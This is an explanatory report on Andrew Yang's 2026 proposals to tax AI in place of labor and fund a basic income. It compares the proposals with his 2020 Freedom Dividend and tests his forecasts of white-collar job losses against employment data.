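# Andrew Yang's 2026 case for taxing AI to protect jobs

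## Who Andrew Yang is and what he proposed in 2026

Andrew Yang is an American entrepreneur and politician who argued in 2026 that the United States should stop taxing labor and start taxing artificial intelligence. He proposed using part of the money for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every adult. Taxing AI was a fringe idea until recently. By October 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) had listed levies that local, state or federal governments could impose, some of which policymakers had already proposed or enacted.

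Yang came to politics from business. In *Ep 40*, a podcast interview, Lonsdale introduced him as a lawyer turned entrepreneur whose early startups had failed. He ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on the Freedom Dividend, a promise of $1,000 a month for every American adult, which Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* classes as a universal basic income. He dropped out in February 2020 and later endorsed Joe Biden, according to International Business Times' *Former Democratic Presidential Candidate Makes Bombshell Claims About Dangers Of AI* (2026). In 2021 he became an independent and launched the Forward Party, which he now co-chairs. In Crooked Media's *Andrew Yang Still Wants To Give You $1,000* (2026), he discussed the possibility that the party's independent candidates could cause Republicans to lose some elections. He also runs the phone company Noble Mobile. Herrera (2026),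 in *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn't building AI*, describes it as a business that gives money back to its customers, at a time when investors would rather fund AI. Yang uses examples from the company's hiring in his case for the tax, and his March newsletter on taxing AI ends with an offer of three months off a Noble Mobile bill.

### The terms

Newspapers use several terms in this debate loosely. The example of a small accounting firm that has a chatbot draft letters to its clients helps define them.

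*Compute* is the processing work that chips in data centers do to train and run AI models. Each time the firm asks for a letter, chips run for a few seconds. A *token* is the unit of text or data that a model reads or produces, often a short word or part of a longer one. Providers usually bill by the token, and a 300-word letter is roughly 400 tokens.

A *compute tax* is a levy on computing power used for AI, charged on the equipment or on its use. The owner of the chips would pay it, and the accounting firm would be affected only if its subscription price rose. A *token tax* is a levy on AI use. It can be a fixed sum per token, like the duty on a gallon of gasoline, or a percentage of what the provider charges or earns. At 3%, a $20 monthly subscription would yield 60 cents. The press often conflates the two taxes. Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’*, for example,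 defines a compute tax as a charge on computing resources and gives a tax on tokens as one version.

The *robot tax*, which Microsoft founder Bill Gates proposed nearly a decade ago, is a tax on machines, or on the firms that install them, when they replace workers. The accounting firm would owe it if it replaced its junior bookkeeper with software, but not if it bought the same software and kept the bookkeeper. It would owe a token tax in either case. *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’* (Angelo, 2026) describes a version for humanoid robots from Zak Kidd, founder of the AI company AskHumans. In the article's example, a hotel replaces a housekeeper who costs $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2, and pays the state a fee for every task the robot performs.

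A *universal basic income*, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every adult, with no means test or work requirement. The bookkeeper who lost the job and the owner who cut it would get the same amount.

### From March to November

In February, Fortune (2026) reported on an Instagram video in which Yang warned that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs to AI within 12 to 18 months.

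Yang proposed the AI tax in March on CNBC's morning program *Squawk Box*. According to Angelo's March 13 article in Fortune, Yang argued that governments use taxes to discourage things and, with human employment under threat, should stop penalizing firms for hiring people. "We should actually try to stop taxing labor," he told the hosts. When one of them asked whether he really meant to shift the tax to AI, he agreed. In Angelo's account, Yang did not give a rate or say what part of the AI business would be taxed.

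About a week later, Yang retold the exchange and expanded his case in *Tax the Bots*, an edition of his newsletter. He pointed to the "token tax" suggested by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as a model. It would take 3% of the industry's revenue. Yang wrote that the tax could fund a UBI "among other measures" and would help preserve millions of jobs. He said Congress had not acted because legislators feared the AI lobby, which had gathered $185 million, even though only 26% of Americans viewed AI favorably.

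In the same newsletter, Yang answers the objection that a tax would give China the lead in AI. He argues that a little more spending will not decide the contest, which will depend on whether models can improve themselves and whether anyone can hold a lasting advantage. He also argues that American and Chinese AI are separating into two spheres of influence anyway. The second argument has some force for a tax on sales to American customers, since Chinese providers might never serve them. The first is weaker because developers need money for the chips and research that improve models, and how much of that money a tax would take depends on a rate that Yang had only borrowed.

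On May 6 The Wall Street Journal published an explainer on the compute tax by Katie Bindley, who interviewed Yang among others. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026) is a short notice of the article. The Journal's piece is paywalled, so this account of Yang's part in it relies on outlets that quoted or summarized it. Moneywise quotes Yang telling the Journal, "We're at a point now where we need to try and preserve jobs," and reports his prediction that AI would "gut white-collar employment". Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* lists trucking, customer service and office work among the fields where concern is growing. MediaPost's *Will Advertisers Pay A Tax For Using AI?* (2026) reports that Bindley presented Yang as a proponent of the compute tax who wants the proceeds to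 fund a UBI.

In May, Yang added a complaint about fairness. He said the taxes that the biggest AI companies pay are "nowhere near commensurate" to the value that AI is going to generate and soak up. He is comparing taxes the companies pay now with value they will capture later, and by that measure almost any fast-growing young company pays too little. To support the complaint, he would need either a forecast of what these companies will pay once they are earning well or evidence that they underpay on what they earn today.

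Yang returned to *Squawk Box* on June 4, and this time he talked about robots as well as AI. Richmond (2026), in *AI CEO On CNBC*, reports three additions to his argument. The first was that companies were on course to spend roughly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and data centers, and could earn that back only if their corporate customers saved hundreds of billions of dollars. "And where is that going to come from? Headcount," Yang said. The scale is about right, since Amazon and Alphabet alone planned around $390 billion of capital spending for 2026. His conclusion that the money must come from headcount is less certain, because customers may also pay for AI that lets them sell something new, and consumers pay for AI too.

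Yang's second addition was an account of what it costs to hire a young person. He put payroll taxes, state unemployment insurance and similar charges at 7 to 10%, and health care at another 8 to 11%, and concluded that "almost half" of the money an employer sets aside for a worker never reaches that worker. But those two items total 15 to 21%. To get near half, he would have to count other things, such as the income and payroll taxes taken out of the worker's pay. Health insurance is also a benefit to the worker, not a tax.

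The third was an admission about his own company, Noble Mobile. When the hosts asked whether companies were hiring fewer beginners because of AI, Yang said, "The easiest people to fire are the people you ..." and that Noble Mobile was "100%" replacing junior analysts and engineers with AI. This is evidence of displacement at only one firm, but it matters more for the design of a tax. A tax on AI use would cover the case Yang described, while a robot tax triggered by layoffs would miss it, because a firm that never hires a junior analyst has dismissed nobody.

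In the same interview he said that an earlier federal program to retrain manufacturing workers in the Midwest had been 0% effective and that support for displaced workers would need new funding. Richmond gives no source for the 0% figure.

In a newsletter that followed that month, *Proposal to tax AI and robots instead of human labor gains attention*, Yang repeated the trillion-dollar argument and presented its conclusion as common sense: "Is AI going to displace human workers? Of course it is." The main difference was that he now thought the media were starting to share his worry about the labor market. In August he turned to spending and proposed $15,000 for families, which Scripps News covered in *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026).

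His most recent known interview as of early December aired on November 28, on the British podcast *Triggernometry*. International Business Times reports that he again predicted the loss of millions of white-collar jobs and said that AI would "decimate" work in media and the arts, with avatars replacing human actors. He also urged the United States and China to slow AI development and cooperate on its risks. In March, by contrast, he had treated the rivalry with China mainly as a poor excuse for not taxing AI. Slowing development also conflicts somewhat with the rest of his plan, since an AI industry that grows more slowly has less revenue to tax.

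### The argument in four premises

Yang makes his case in interviews and short newsletters and has not set it out step by step. Put in order, it rests on four premises:

1. AI will remove jobs on a large scale, office jobs first and jobs such as trucking after them.
2. The largest AI firms pay too little tax for the value they take.
3. Taxing AI instead of labor would preserve jobs.
4. The revenue can fund a basic income.

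Either of these claims could be true without the other. If AI firms pay too little tax but the labor market holds up, the case for taxing them more is one of ordinary fairness. The country might want a basic income after mass job losses, but it would have no special reason to make AI companies fund it if they already paid all they owed.

The third and fourth premises are in tension. "We generally tax things we want less of," Yang wrote in March, but a tax that reduces the use of AI also reduces its own revenue. Suppose the accounting firm can replace a bookkeeper who costs $60,000 a year with software that costs $5,000. A 3% tax, passed on in full, adds $150 to the price of the software. The firm still buys it, the government collects $150, and the bookkeeper loses the job. A tax high enough to save the job would have to multiply the software's price many times over, and then the firm wouldn't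 buy it and the government would collect nothing. Across a whole economy, a tax could save some jobs and still raise revenue, because replacing a worker with AI saves much less money in some cases than in others. But Yang recommends his rate because it "could raise billions very quickly," and most buyers of AI would hardly notice a tax at that rate.

On the fourth premise, Yang presents a basic income as a way to help people through the disruption and does not claim that it would replace what they get from work. Market Realist's *Andrew Yang makes a 'catastrophic' prediction* describes an interview in which he said that the growth of AI companies would let a token tax raise "big numbers very quickly" for a basic income, but that people would still need purpose, structure and a community.

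### What he has left open

In his statements on the tax, Yang does not specify what exactly the government would tax, at what rate, which taxes on labor it would eliminate, or who would collect the new tax.

Yang has at various times spoken of a tax on AI, a tax on robots and Amodei's token tax, and the Journal classed his proposal as a compute tax. Michel (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also said in June that Yang wanted a "tax on computing power", but linked to Angelo's article, in which Yang talks only of taxing AI. The choice of what to tax determines who pays. In Ramzanali's list, data center operators and chip traders pay the taxes on chips, AI companies and their business customers pay the token tax, and employers pay the robot tax. Kidd, who advocates taxing robots by the task, thinks a tax on AI would be unworkable because nobody in an ordinary office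 can tell where the AI's work stops and the human's begins. This is a serious problem for a tax on replacing workers, but only a small one for a tax set as a percentage of Anthropic's revenue.

Yang comes closest to naming a tax rate when he quotes Amodei's suggestion of 3%. He urges legislators to take it up, but he has not said whether 3% is the rate he wants, a starting point, or just proof that someone in the industry is willing to pay.

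Yang has also not said who would collect the tax. The federal government would probably collect a revenue tax on a handful of very large companies, but the taxes he complained about on CNBC fund both federal and state programs. The payroll tax funds Social Security and Medicare, which are federal, while each state runs its own unemployment insurance. If Washington collected the AI tax and the states gave up their charges on employers, Washington would have to send some of the revenue to the states.

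The labor taxes are the largest gap. Taken literally, "stop taxing labor" would eliminate most federal revenue. Individual income taxes alone brought in $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of the total, by Angelo's figures. The only hint of a narrower plan is the headline of VladTV's *Andrew Yang*, a June 5 interview in which he agrees with Amazon founder Jeff Bezos that the bottom half of Americans should pay no income tax. People who earn $100,000 or less pay only about 15% of the income tax, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center estimate that Angelo cites, so exempting the bottom half would cost less than $390 billion a year. But it would leave in place the payroll tax, which employers pay for each new hire and which Yang complained about in June.

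Yang has not said how much of the AI tax would replace lost revenue from taxes on labor, so nobody can say how much would be left to spend. He has promised the money to a basic income and "other measures", and has said that displaced workers need new funding too.

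## From the Freedom Dividend to a tax on AI

The Freedom Dividend, which Yang proposed when he ran for president, was far more specific than his 2026 proposal. It set an amount, a tax rate and rules about who could collect it, so economists could estimate its cost. The 2026 proposal grew out of that plan but uses a different tax and has a partly different purpose.

### How the dividend would have worked

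Yang promised $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, to every American over 18. The money would have come mainly from a 10% value-added tax (VAT) and savings on existing welfare programs, according to PolitiFact's guide *Andrew Yang’s universal basic income proposal, explained* (Jacobson, 2019). People who had not finished high school would have had to wait until they were 20 to receive the payments, according to The Washington Times (2019).

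People already on benefits would have had to choose between the dividend and some of those benefits. Santens, a longtime advocate of basic income, lists which ones in *There is No Policy Proposal by Any 2020 Presidential Candidate More Progressive*. Anyone taking the dividend would give up cash welfare, food stamps, the nutrition program for mothers and small children, and Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled. They would keep Social Security, disability insurance, unemployment insurance, housing assistance and veterans' disability pay, and get the $1,000 a month on top. In one of Santens's examples, a single mother who receives $583 a month in cash welfare and food stamps would gain $417 a month by switching to the dividend.

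Santens defends making people choose between the dividend and their existing benefits by pointing to the incentive to work. A man with $750 a month in benefits who takes a job paying $2,000 loses the benefits, so the job makes him only $1,250 better off. If he were on the dividend, he would gain the full $2,000. Yang also thought most people would be glad to switch. He told reporters, according to CBS News, that the vast majority of recipients were getting around $500 or $600 a month and lived in fear of losing it over a missed form. Santens mentions a social worker who asked 38 clients which they would choose, and only two wanted to keep their benefits. That is a very small and informal survey, but the result isn't surprising, since the dividend offered them more money and no paperwork.

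The choice worked less well for people whose benefits were already close to $1,000. Someone on $950 a month would gain $50 by switching, but if shops passed on the whole VAT, about $91 of every $1,000 they spent would be tax, leaving them slightly poorer than before. Keeping the old benefits would be worse still, and Santens concedes that it could reduce people's spending power by up to 10%. Yang suggested raising those people's benefits to compensate, which would have added to the cost.

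### A tax on "the Amazons of the world"

A VAT is collected at each sale along the supply chain. Suppose a retailer buys a speaker for $70 and sells it for $100. At 10%, the retailer charges the customer $10 in tax, subtracts the $7 in tax it paid its supplier, and sends the government $3. Because every firm in the chain does the same, the tax is hard to dodge. In his 2021 book *Forward*, quoted by Stanford HAI, Yang called it "impossible to wriggle out of." This mattered to him because of companies like Amazon, which, by Santens's figures, paid no federal income tax on $11.2 billion of profit in 2018.

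In a 2019 television interview that ABC Radio reported, Yang said the VAT would "fall on the Amazons of the world" and raise over $800 billion a year at half the usual European rate. He compared his plan to the yearly dividend that Alaska has paid residents from oil money since 1982, except that his would use "technology money".

The comparison with Alaska makes the plan look better than it is. Alaska pays between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, not $12,000, and the money comes from oil and mineral leases, which don't raise the price of groceries. A VAT applies to groceries and haircuts as well as speakers. To raise $800 billion at 10%, it would have to cover $8 trillion of spending, or 40% of the $20 trillion economy Yang described. Amazon would send in much of that money, but its customers would bear most of it if prices rose by the amount of the tax.

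Santens accepts that a VAT on its own falls hardest on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income. The dividend reverses this, because a person would have to spend $10,000 a month before the tax cancelled out the payment. A UBI Center study that Santens cites found that 86% of people would end up with more money. Disposable income would rise by almost 120% in the poorest tenth and fall by 4% in the richest. These figures are a good answer to the charge that the plan was regressive, but they don't show whether the government could afford it.

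### The gap in the budget

Steve Fazzari, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, estimated the plan's cost for Jacobson. He said it would pay roughly 210 million adults a total of "well over $2 trillion" a year, or about 10% of gross domestic product (GDP). The payments work out to $2.5 trillion, so Yang's VAT would have covered about a third. After counting the VAT and the savings on welfare, Fazzari still found a shortfall of about 3.3% of GDP, or some $660 billion a year in a $20 trillion economy.

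Even the 3.3% figure may be too optimistic. Shrinking the gap from 10% of GDP to 3.3% would take about $1.3 trillion from the VAT and welfare savings combined. If the VAT raises $800 billion, welfare savings have to supply around $500 billion. But the four programs on Santens's list cost the federal government well under $200 billion a year at the time. Santens calls the list partial, but the programs it leaves out would have to supply more than $300 billion to close the difference.

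Yang also counted on public savings and economic growth to help fund the dividend. He expected savings from higher employment and reductions in imprisonment, homelessness and emergency room visits, as Stanford HAI reports. At a CNN town hall in April 2019 he promised two million new jobs, and his website put the permanent gain to the economy at about $2.5 trillion by 2025. The growth figure came from a 2017 simulation by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, that assumed the government would borrow to fund the payments. In the same model, most of the growth disappeared when taxes funded them instead. Yang was proposing a tax, so he could not count on the larger figure. Fazzari agreed that extra growth would bring in some revenue and reduce the effective cost, but gave no figure.

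Other critics asked whether this was the best use of so much money. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research group, estimated that a basic income would cost $30 trillion to $40 trillion over ten years. Jacobson calls the plan the center examined somewhat more modest than Yang's, but it would cost more per year, so if its payments were smaller, they would have to go to more people. Roger Noll, a Stanford economist, thought it would be easier to expand the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, because moderates and conservatives might vote for it. Fazzari leaned toward a program that guarantees people jobs.

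Yang told those who wanted to target the money that the government is bad at targeting. In 2021 he pointed to a $46.5 billion fund for renters, 89% of which was still unspent eight months after Congress authorized it. This is a fair point about speed, but a slow program for renters is weak grounds for sending $12,000 to people who don't need it.

### The story of the factory jobs

Yang explained his reasoning for the dividend in his book *The War on Normal People* (2018) and repeated it throughout the campaign. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2018), he said that automation was already well under way but was hidden by a low unemployment rate, which counts only people who are looking for work. The share of adults working or looking for work had fallen to about 62.9%, which he called a multi-decade low. Some of that fall came from baby boomers retiring rather than from automation.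 Among people aged 25 to 54, the share had slipped only from about 84% in 2000 to 82%.

Yang's argument centered on the industrial Midwest. He said Donald Trump won the 2016 election because "we automated away 4 million manufacturing jobs" in the swing states. He predicted that technology would next eliminate retail, call center and fast food jobs and, "most disastrously, the trucking jobs". According to Stanford HAI, he expected one in three American workers to lose their jobs within 12 years.

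The figure of four million factory jobs cannot be right for the states Yang listed on ABC. Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin together had only about 3.4 million such jobs in 2000. The figure is more plausible for the whole country, which lost more than five million factory jobs between 2000 and 2010.

It is harder to say whether automation caused the losses. Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University produced the best-known estimate in Yang's favor in 2015, attributing about 88% of the losses to rising productivity. They calculated how many people the factories of 2010 would have needed if each worker had produced only as much as in 2000, and attributed the difference between that number and actual employment to productivity. In 2018, Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute, a labor research center, raised two problems with this kind of calculation. Much of the measured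 growth came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output even if the factory ships the same number of chips. A firm that moves its most labor-intensive work to China also has higher output per American worker, even if it hasn't automated anything.

There is also direct evidence that trade eliminated jobs. In 2016 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated about a million American factory jobs between 1999 and 2011, and at least two million jobs in the whole economy. The timing is also consistent with this, since factory employment had stayed near 17 million or above for decades while machines improved, then dropped sharply around the time China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. A million is still a minority of the factory jobs lost, so automation and two recessions could explain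 some of the rest. But Yang's flat statement that "we automated away" four million jobs goes well beyond what anyone has shown.

This matters for the AI tax because Yang still uses the Midwest as his precedent. StationLM's *Tim Cook’s Legacy + The Future of U.B.I. With Andrew Yang* summarizes a 2026 podcast interview in which he again said that the automation of factory jobs explained Trump's victory and drew Yang himself into politics. If imports did much of the damage, the Midwest is weaker evidence of what machines do to employment. It better supports his other claim, that when a region loses its main employer, its workers do not simply move on to equally good jobs.

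### What changed between 2020 and 2026

| | 2020 campaign | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk first | Retail, call centers, fast food and trucking, after the factories | Office jobs, with trucking later |
| Speed | One in three workers within 12 years | Millions of office workers within 12 to 18 months |
| Tax | 10% VAT on consumption | A tax on AI, with 3% of revenue as the model |
| Existing taxes on labor | No cut in the plan | "Stop taxing labor" |
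| Payment | $1,000 a month for each adult | A basic income, plus $15,000 for families |
| Aim | Help people through the loss of work | Preserve jobs and fund a basic income |

Yang has nearly reversed the order in which he expects jobs to be lost. Fore (2026), in *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose*, quotes his list of threatened workers, which includes marketers, coders, designers, lawyers, accountants and call center workers. Of these, only call center workers were also on his list at the town hall. He now expects office job losses to hurt dry cleaners, dog walkers and restaurants as their customers lose their pay. In 2019 he was most worried about truck drivers, a forecast discussed in the next section.

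Yang tends to play down the change in the tax. In an interview posted on the transcription service Cockatoo, he welcomed President Trump's proposal to pay people a $2,000 "tariff dividend" and said the source of the money made no difference to a family. "You could say, in my case, it was an AI tax," he added. His tax was actually a VAT, which would have applied to AI subscriptions at the same rate as to unrelated purchases such as sandwiches.

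The two taxes also have different effects on a firm's decision to automate. Under the VAT, the accounting firm considering $5,000 of software would pay $500 in tax and then get the $500 back as a credit, leaving its choice between the bookkeeper and the software unchanged. The firm would not get back the $150 that a 3% tax on AI would add, so that tax gives it a slight reason to keep the bookkeeper. The VAT also fit poorly with what Yang says now, because most people shop with their wages, which makes a tax on what they buy largely a tax on labor.

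Yang gave up a larger tax base when he switched from a VAT to an AI tax. To match the $800 billion a year he expected from the VAT, a 3% tax would need about $27 trillion of annual AI sales, which is more than the American economy produced in 2019. An AI tax can be sensible even if it raises far less than the VAT, but it cannot simply replace the VAT in his old plan.

### $15,000 for families

The proposed payment has also been changing. In July Yang was promoting a book of essays called *Hey Yang, Where's My Thousand Bucks?*, and Crooked Media's interview with him took its title from the book. On August 18 Scripps News reported that he was proposing $15,000 for families and thought political leaders had been slow to confront the economic challenges of AI.

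It is unclear which families would qualify, whether they would be paid once or every year, and how the payments would be funded. The clearest difference from the Freedom Dividend is that the new sum goes to families rather than individuals. If paid yearly, it would give a single parent $3,000 more than the 2020 plan and a married couple $9,000 less. Yearly payments to all of the roughly 130 million American households would cost about $2 trillion, so the plan would not be a cheap substitute. A one-time payment would be closer to the pandemic stimulus checks than to a basic income.

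Yang may also be moving away from paying everyone the same amount. StationLM's *Prof G Markets*, a summary of another 2026 podcast, reports that he supports a negative income tax alongside a basic income. Under a negative income tax, people with no earnings get the full payment, and it shrinks as they earn more. This is much cheaper up front than paying everyone the same amount, and similar to the tax credit Noll recommended in 2019. It also brings back some of what the Freedom Dividend was meant to remove, since workers would again lose part of the payment with each raise.

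### Replacing lost pay or saving jobs

A basic income gives people money to live on, on the assumption that many jobs will disappear. A tax meant to discourage automation is an attempt to save those jobs. Others who want to tax AI usually put one purpose first. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel's hostile survey of the proposals, reports that the economist Simon Johnson wants a compute tax considered "in order to slow down automation," while President Trump wants AI firms to "give something back to the public". Yang made clear in his March newsletter that he has both purposes.

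The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the dividend was never large enough to replace a job. According to The Washington Times, Yang argued in 2019 that $12,000 a year "is barely enough to live on" and that people would still have to work. A critic whose column is excerpted in Briefly's *Why universal basic income still can't meet the challenges* calculates that two parents with two children, living on the dividend alone, would fall 25% short of the poverty line. The median American worker earns about $53,000, more than four times the payment. Someone who supports a basic income of this size therefore has good reason to want jobs to survive as well.

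Asked about AI in 2023, Yang told Fortune that without "meaningful countermeasures or ways to help people transition", the country should be careful to protect people through a rocky period. The country still has no basic income. The most coherent account of his position is that he wants to preserve jobs for now because nothing is in place to support people who lose them, and he wants the payment because he doesn't believe most of those jobs can be preserved for long. This fits his behavior. He has supported a basic income in every version of the plan, while job preservation came in with the AI tax, and his own company is replacing junior staff with AI.

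Yang still faces a design problem, because a tax meant to slow automation would look different from one meant to fund payments. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, now wants a tax that makes companies pay for the economic damage they do by automating. Companies could avoid it by giving workers a four-day week at full pay, cutting prices or supporting the people they displace. If every company did one of these things, the tax would achieve its purpose but raise no money.

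An advocate interviewed on TaxProf Blog favors the opposite design, a tax on AI whose revenue "would grow as unemployment grows", so that help is proportional to the harm. The advocate would spend the money on new public jobs and finds a small basic income "dystopic". But the tax is close to the one Yang borrowed from Amodei. A 3% levy on revenue raises the most money when companies use AI the most, so it is much better suited to funding the basic income Yang has wanted since 2018 than to saving the jobs he now says he wants to save.

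## Will AI remove office jobs first and trucking jobs next?

A month before he proposed the tax, Yang predicted in a blog essay, *The End of the Office*, that AI would "kick millions of white-collar workers to the curb" within 12 to 18 months. He put the number of white-collar workers in the United States at about 70 million and expected it to fall by 20 to 50% "in the next several years." The essay doesn't mention truck drivers; his forecast about them comes from his May interview with The Wall Street Journal.

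A fall of 20 to 50% would mean 14 to 35 million fewer office jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 163.6 million Americans had work in October, so Yang's range is roughly 9 to 21% of all employment. If everyone who lost an office job kept looking for work and found none, the unemployment rate would rise from about 4% to between 12 and 25%. The top of that range is close to the rate in the worst year of the Great Depression. Yang expects many laid-off office workers to find other work, often part-time and for much less money, but he doesn't estimate how many.

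Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns AI Will Displace Millions of White-Collar Workers* dates the essay to mid-February 2026, so the deadline for the first part of the forecast falls between February and August 2027. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, but it is possible to check whether the economy is changing anywhere near fast enough to meet it.

First, Yang's "millions" needs a stricter definition. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Labor Department figures showing that American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. That is around 19 million a year, nearly all for reasons unrelated to AI. Several million office workers will therefore lose their jobs by August 2027 regardless of AI. The forecast is informative only if it means that AI will cause the losses and that they will outnumber the new office jobs. The smallest loss that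 counts as "millions" is two million, or about 111,000 jobs a month over 18 months.

### How one company's cuts would spread

In Yang's account, when a company uses AI to cut staff, investors bid up its shares. Its competitors respond by cutting staff too, and the shares of any that hold back fall. He says the people who lose their jobs then spend less, which hurts businesses near their homes and offices.

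Share prices don't rise after layoffs as reliably as Yang's argument requires. About a week after his essay, the payments company Block said it would cut its staff by nearly half because of AI, and its shares jumped by around a fifth. But Goldman Sachs analysts had found in late 2025 that companies' shares fell about 2% on average after recent layoff announcements. Investors may take a layoff as a sign of efficiency or of weak sales.

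Competitors can also respond by looking for new customers instead of cutting staff. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to do twice as many tax returns with the same staff and lowers its prices. A rival could fire half its accountants to match those prices, or it could keep them and go after people who do their own taxes. Which is more profitable depends on how many more returns people will buy when the price falls. Lower prices probably wouldn't sell many more tax returns, but they could sell much more software.

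Yang's claim about local businesses has better support. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated in 2010 that each new manufacturing job in an American city created 1.6 jobs in local services there, and that skilled jobs created more. Losing such jobs should therefore reduce local service jobs too. Moretti was comparing cities, and some of what one city gains another loses, so the effect on the whole country would be smaller. The effect also depends on office workers losing a lot of income.

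Yang relies heavily on a private conversation as evidence that the process has begun. The chief executive of a publicly traded tech company told him the firm was cutting 15% of its workers now and would probably cut another 20% in two years and another 20% two years after that, adding, "After that, who knows?" These cuts would remove 46% of the company's jobs in about four years, close to the top of Yang's range for the whole country. But this is one unnamed company in the industry where cuts are easiest to find, and only the 15% cut was already happening.

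Tech companies had another reason to shrink, since they have admitted to hiring too many people during the pandemic, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). It reports that the industry group containing tech and social media firms lost 115,000 jobs in the year to August, leaving employment in the group at its lowest level since 2015.

Surveys of many more executives have produced results that seem to conflict. International Business Times UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. Four months later, KPMG surveyed 400 American chief executives, and nearly nine in ten expected to hire more workers, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026). Both results can be true, since an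 executive may expect AI to shrink customer service while the company as a whole grows. But the KPMG result makes it hard to treat one executive's plan to cut nearly half the staff as typical.

Executives know more about what they have done than what they will do in 2028. In a survey reported in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026), more than 90% said AI had had no impact on employment.

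Yang also writes, without giving a source, that "up to 52%" of recent graduates are underemployed, meaning they work in jobs that don't need a degree. The same figure appears in a 2024 report by the Burning Glass Institute and the Strada Education Foundation, which mostly followed people who graduated before ChatGPT existed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses a different method and usually gets a figure of around 40%, as it did long before chatbots became a concern. Underemployment is a real problem for graduates, but its level alone is very weak evidence about AI's effect.

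### Tasks, jobs and total employment

In one of Yang's examples, a relative had AI build a website in minutes, when a designer would have needed days. This is good evidence that AI can do a task, but weaker evidence that firms will cut a job, and even weaker evidence that the country will have fewer jobs in total.

A bookkeeper at the accounting firm reconciles accounts, chases clients for missing receipts and notices when an invoice looks odd. Software that reconciles the accounts does only one of these tasks, so the firm might keep the bookkeeper for the others. If the firm cuts the job and the bookkeeper finds work at a building company, total employment doesn't change. The bookkeeper may still be worse off, with lower pay or months without pay.

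Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, based his argument in a July essay on the difference between tasks and jobs, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). McCrory wrote that people use Anthropic's Claude model for some of the tasks in many occupations, but that Claude didn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database. A firm can still cut jobs when software does only part of the work. If software takes over 30% of the work of ten bookkeepers, the firm can cut three of them and divide the remaining work among the other seven.

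Whether AI removes a job depends partly on the kind of work. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) compares customer service representatives with interior designers. AI can do some of the work in both jobs, but interior designers have less structured tasks and often have to visit the site, so AI is more likely to make designers more productive than to replace them. If that makes their services cheaper, customers may buy enough extra design work to keep them all employed.

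Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone back and forth about job losses from AI. In May 2025 he warned that half of all junior office jobs could disappear by 2030, if not much sooner, and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. A year later he said that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's whole day. By June 2026 he was again saying that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Yang got the idea for his 3% tax from Amodei, but Amodei's changing statements don't offer much support for Yang's timetable.

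Many firms have also barely started using AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 25% of American workplaces used it. A small effect on employment today could therefore be followed by either a large or a small one later.

### What has happened since February

The national figures don't look like the start of the wave of job losses Yang predicts. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects the official monthly series, shows that employers added a net 773,000 jobs between February and November. Unemployment fell from 4.4% to 4.0%.

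The job market isn't healthy in every respect, though. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) points out that unemployment fell that month because people stopped looking for work, and that the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year. Some of these people may have stopped looking after losing office jobs. But retirement also shrinks the labor force, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its population estimates every January, which makes comparisons across the new year unreliable.

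Office workers in particular were doing reasonably well. In October, 2.6% of people with a bachelor's degree were unemployed, compared with 3.8% of those with only a high school diploma. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That sector includes law, accounting and consulting firms, but also temp agencies and garbage collection, so not all of these were office jobs. Still, if AI were eliminating 111,000 office jobs a month, this sector is one of the first places the losses should show up.

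AI could still be holding back growth. Goldman economist Elsie Peng scored occupations by how easily AI could replace the worker and by how much it could help the worker, using an index from the International Monetary Fund. She then looked at how employment had changed in each kind of occupation. She estimated that over the previous year AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaced people and added about 9,000 where it helped them, according to Fortune (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month was enough to raise unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. A similar Morgan Stanley analysis put the effect at 0.1 points at most, according to Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026).

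Peng thinks the true loss is probably smaller, because her method doesn't fully count the people hired to build data centers or the extra demand that comes from higher productivity. By June, Goldman's estimate had fallen to about 11,000 jobs a month. The construction jobs are a large offset for now. The bank estimates that construction tied to data centers employs 319,000 more people than it would if it had followed the wider industry's trend since 2022. Few laid-off accountants will take these jobs, which end when the buildings are finished.

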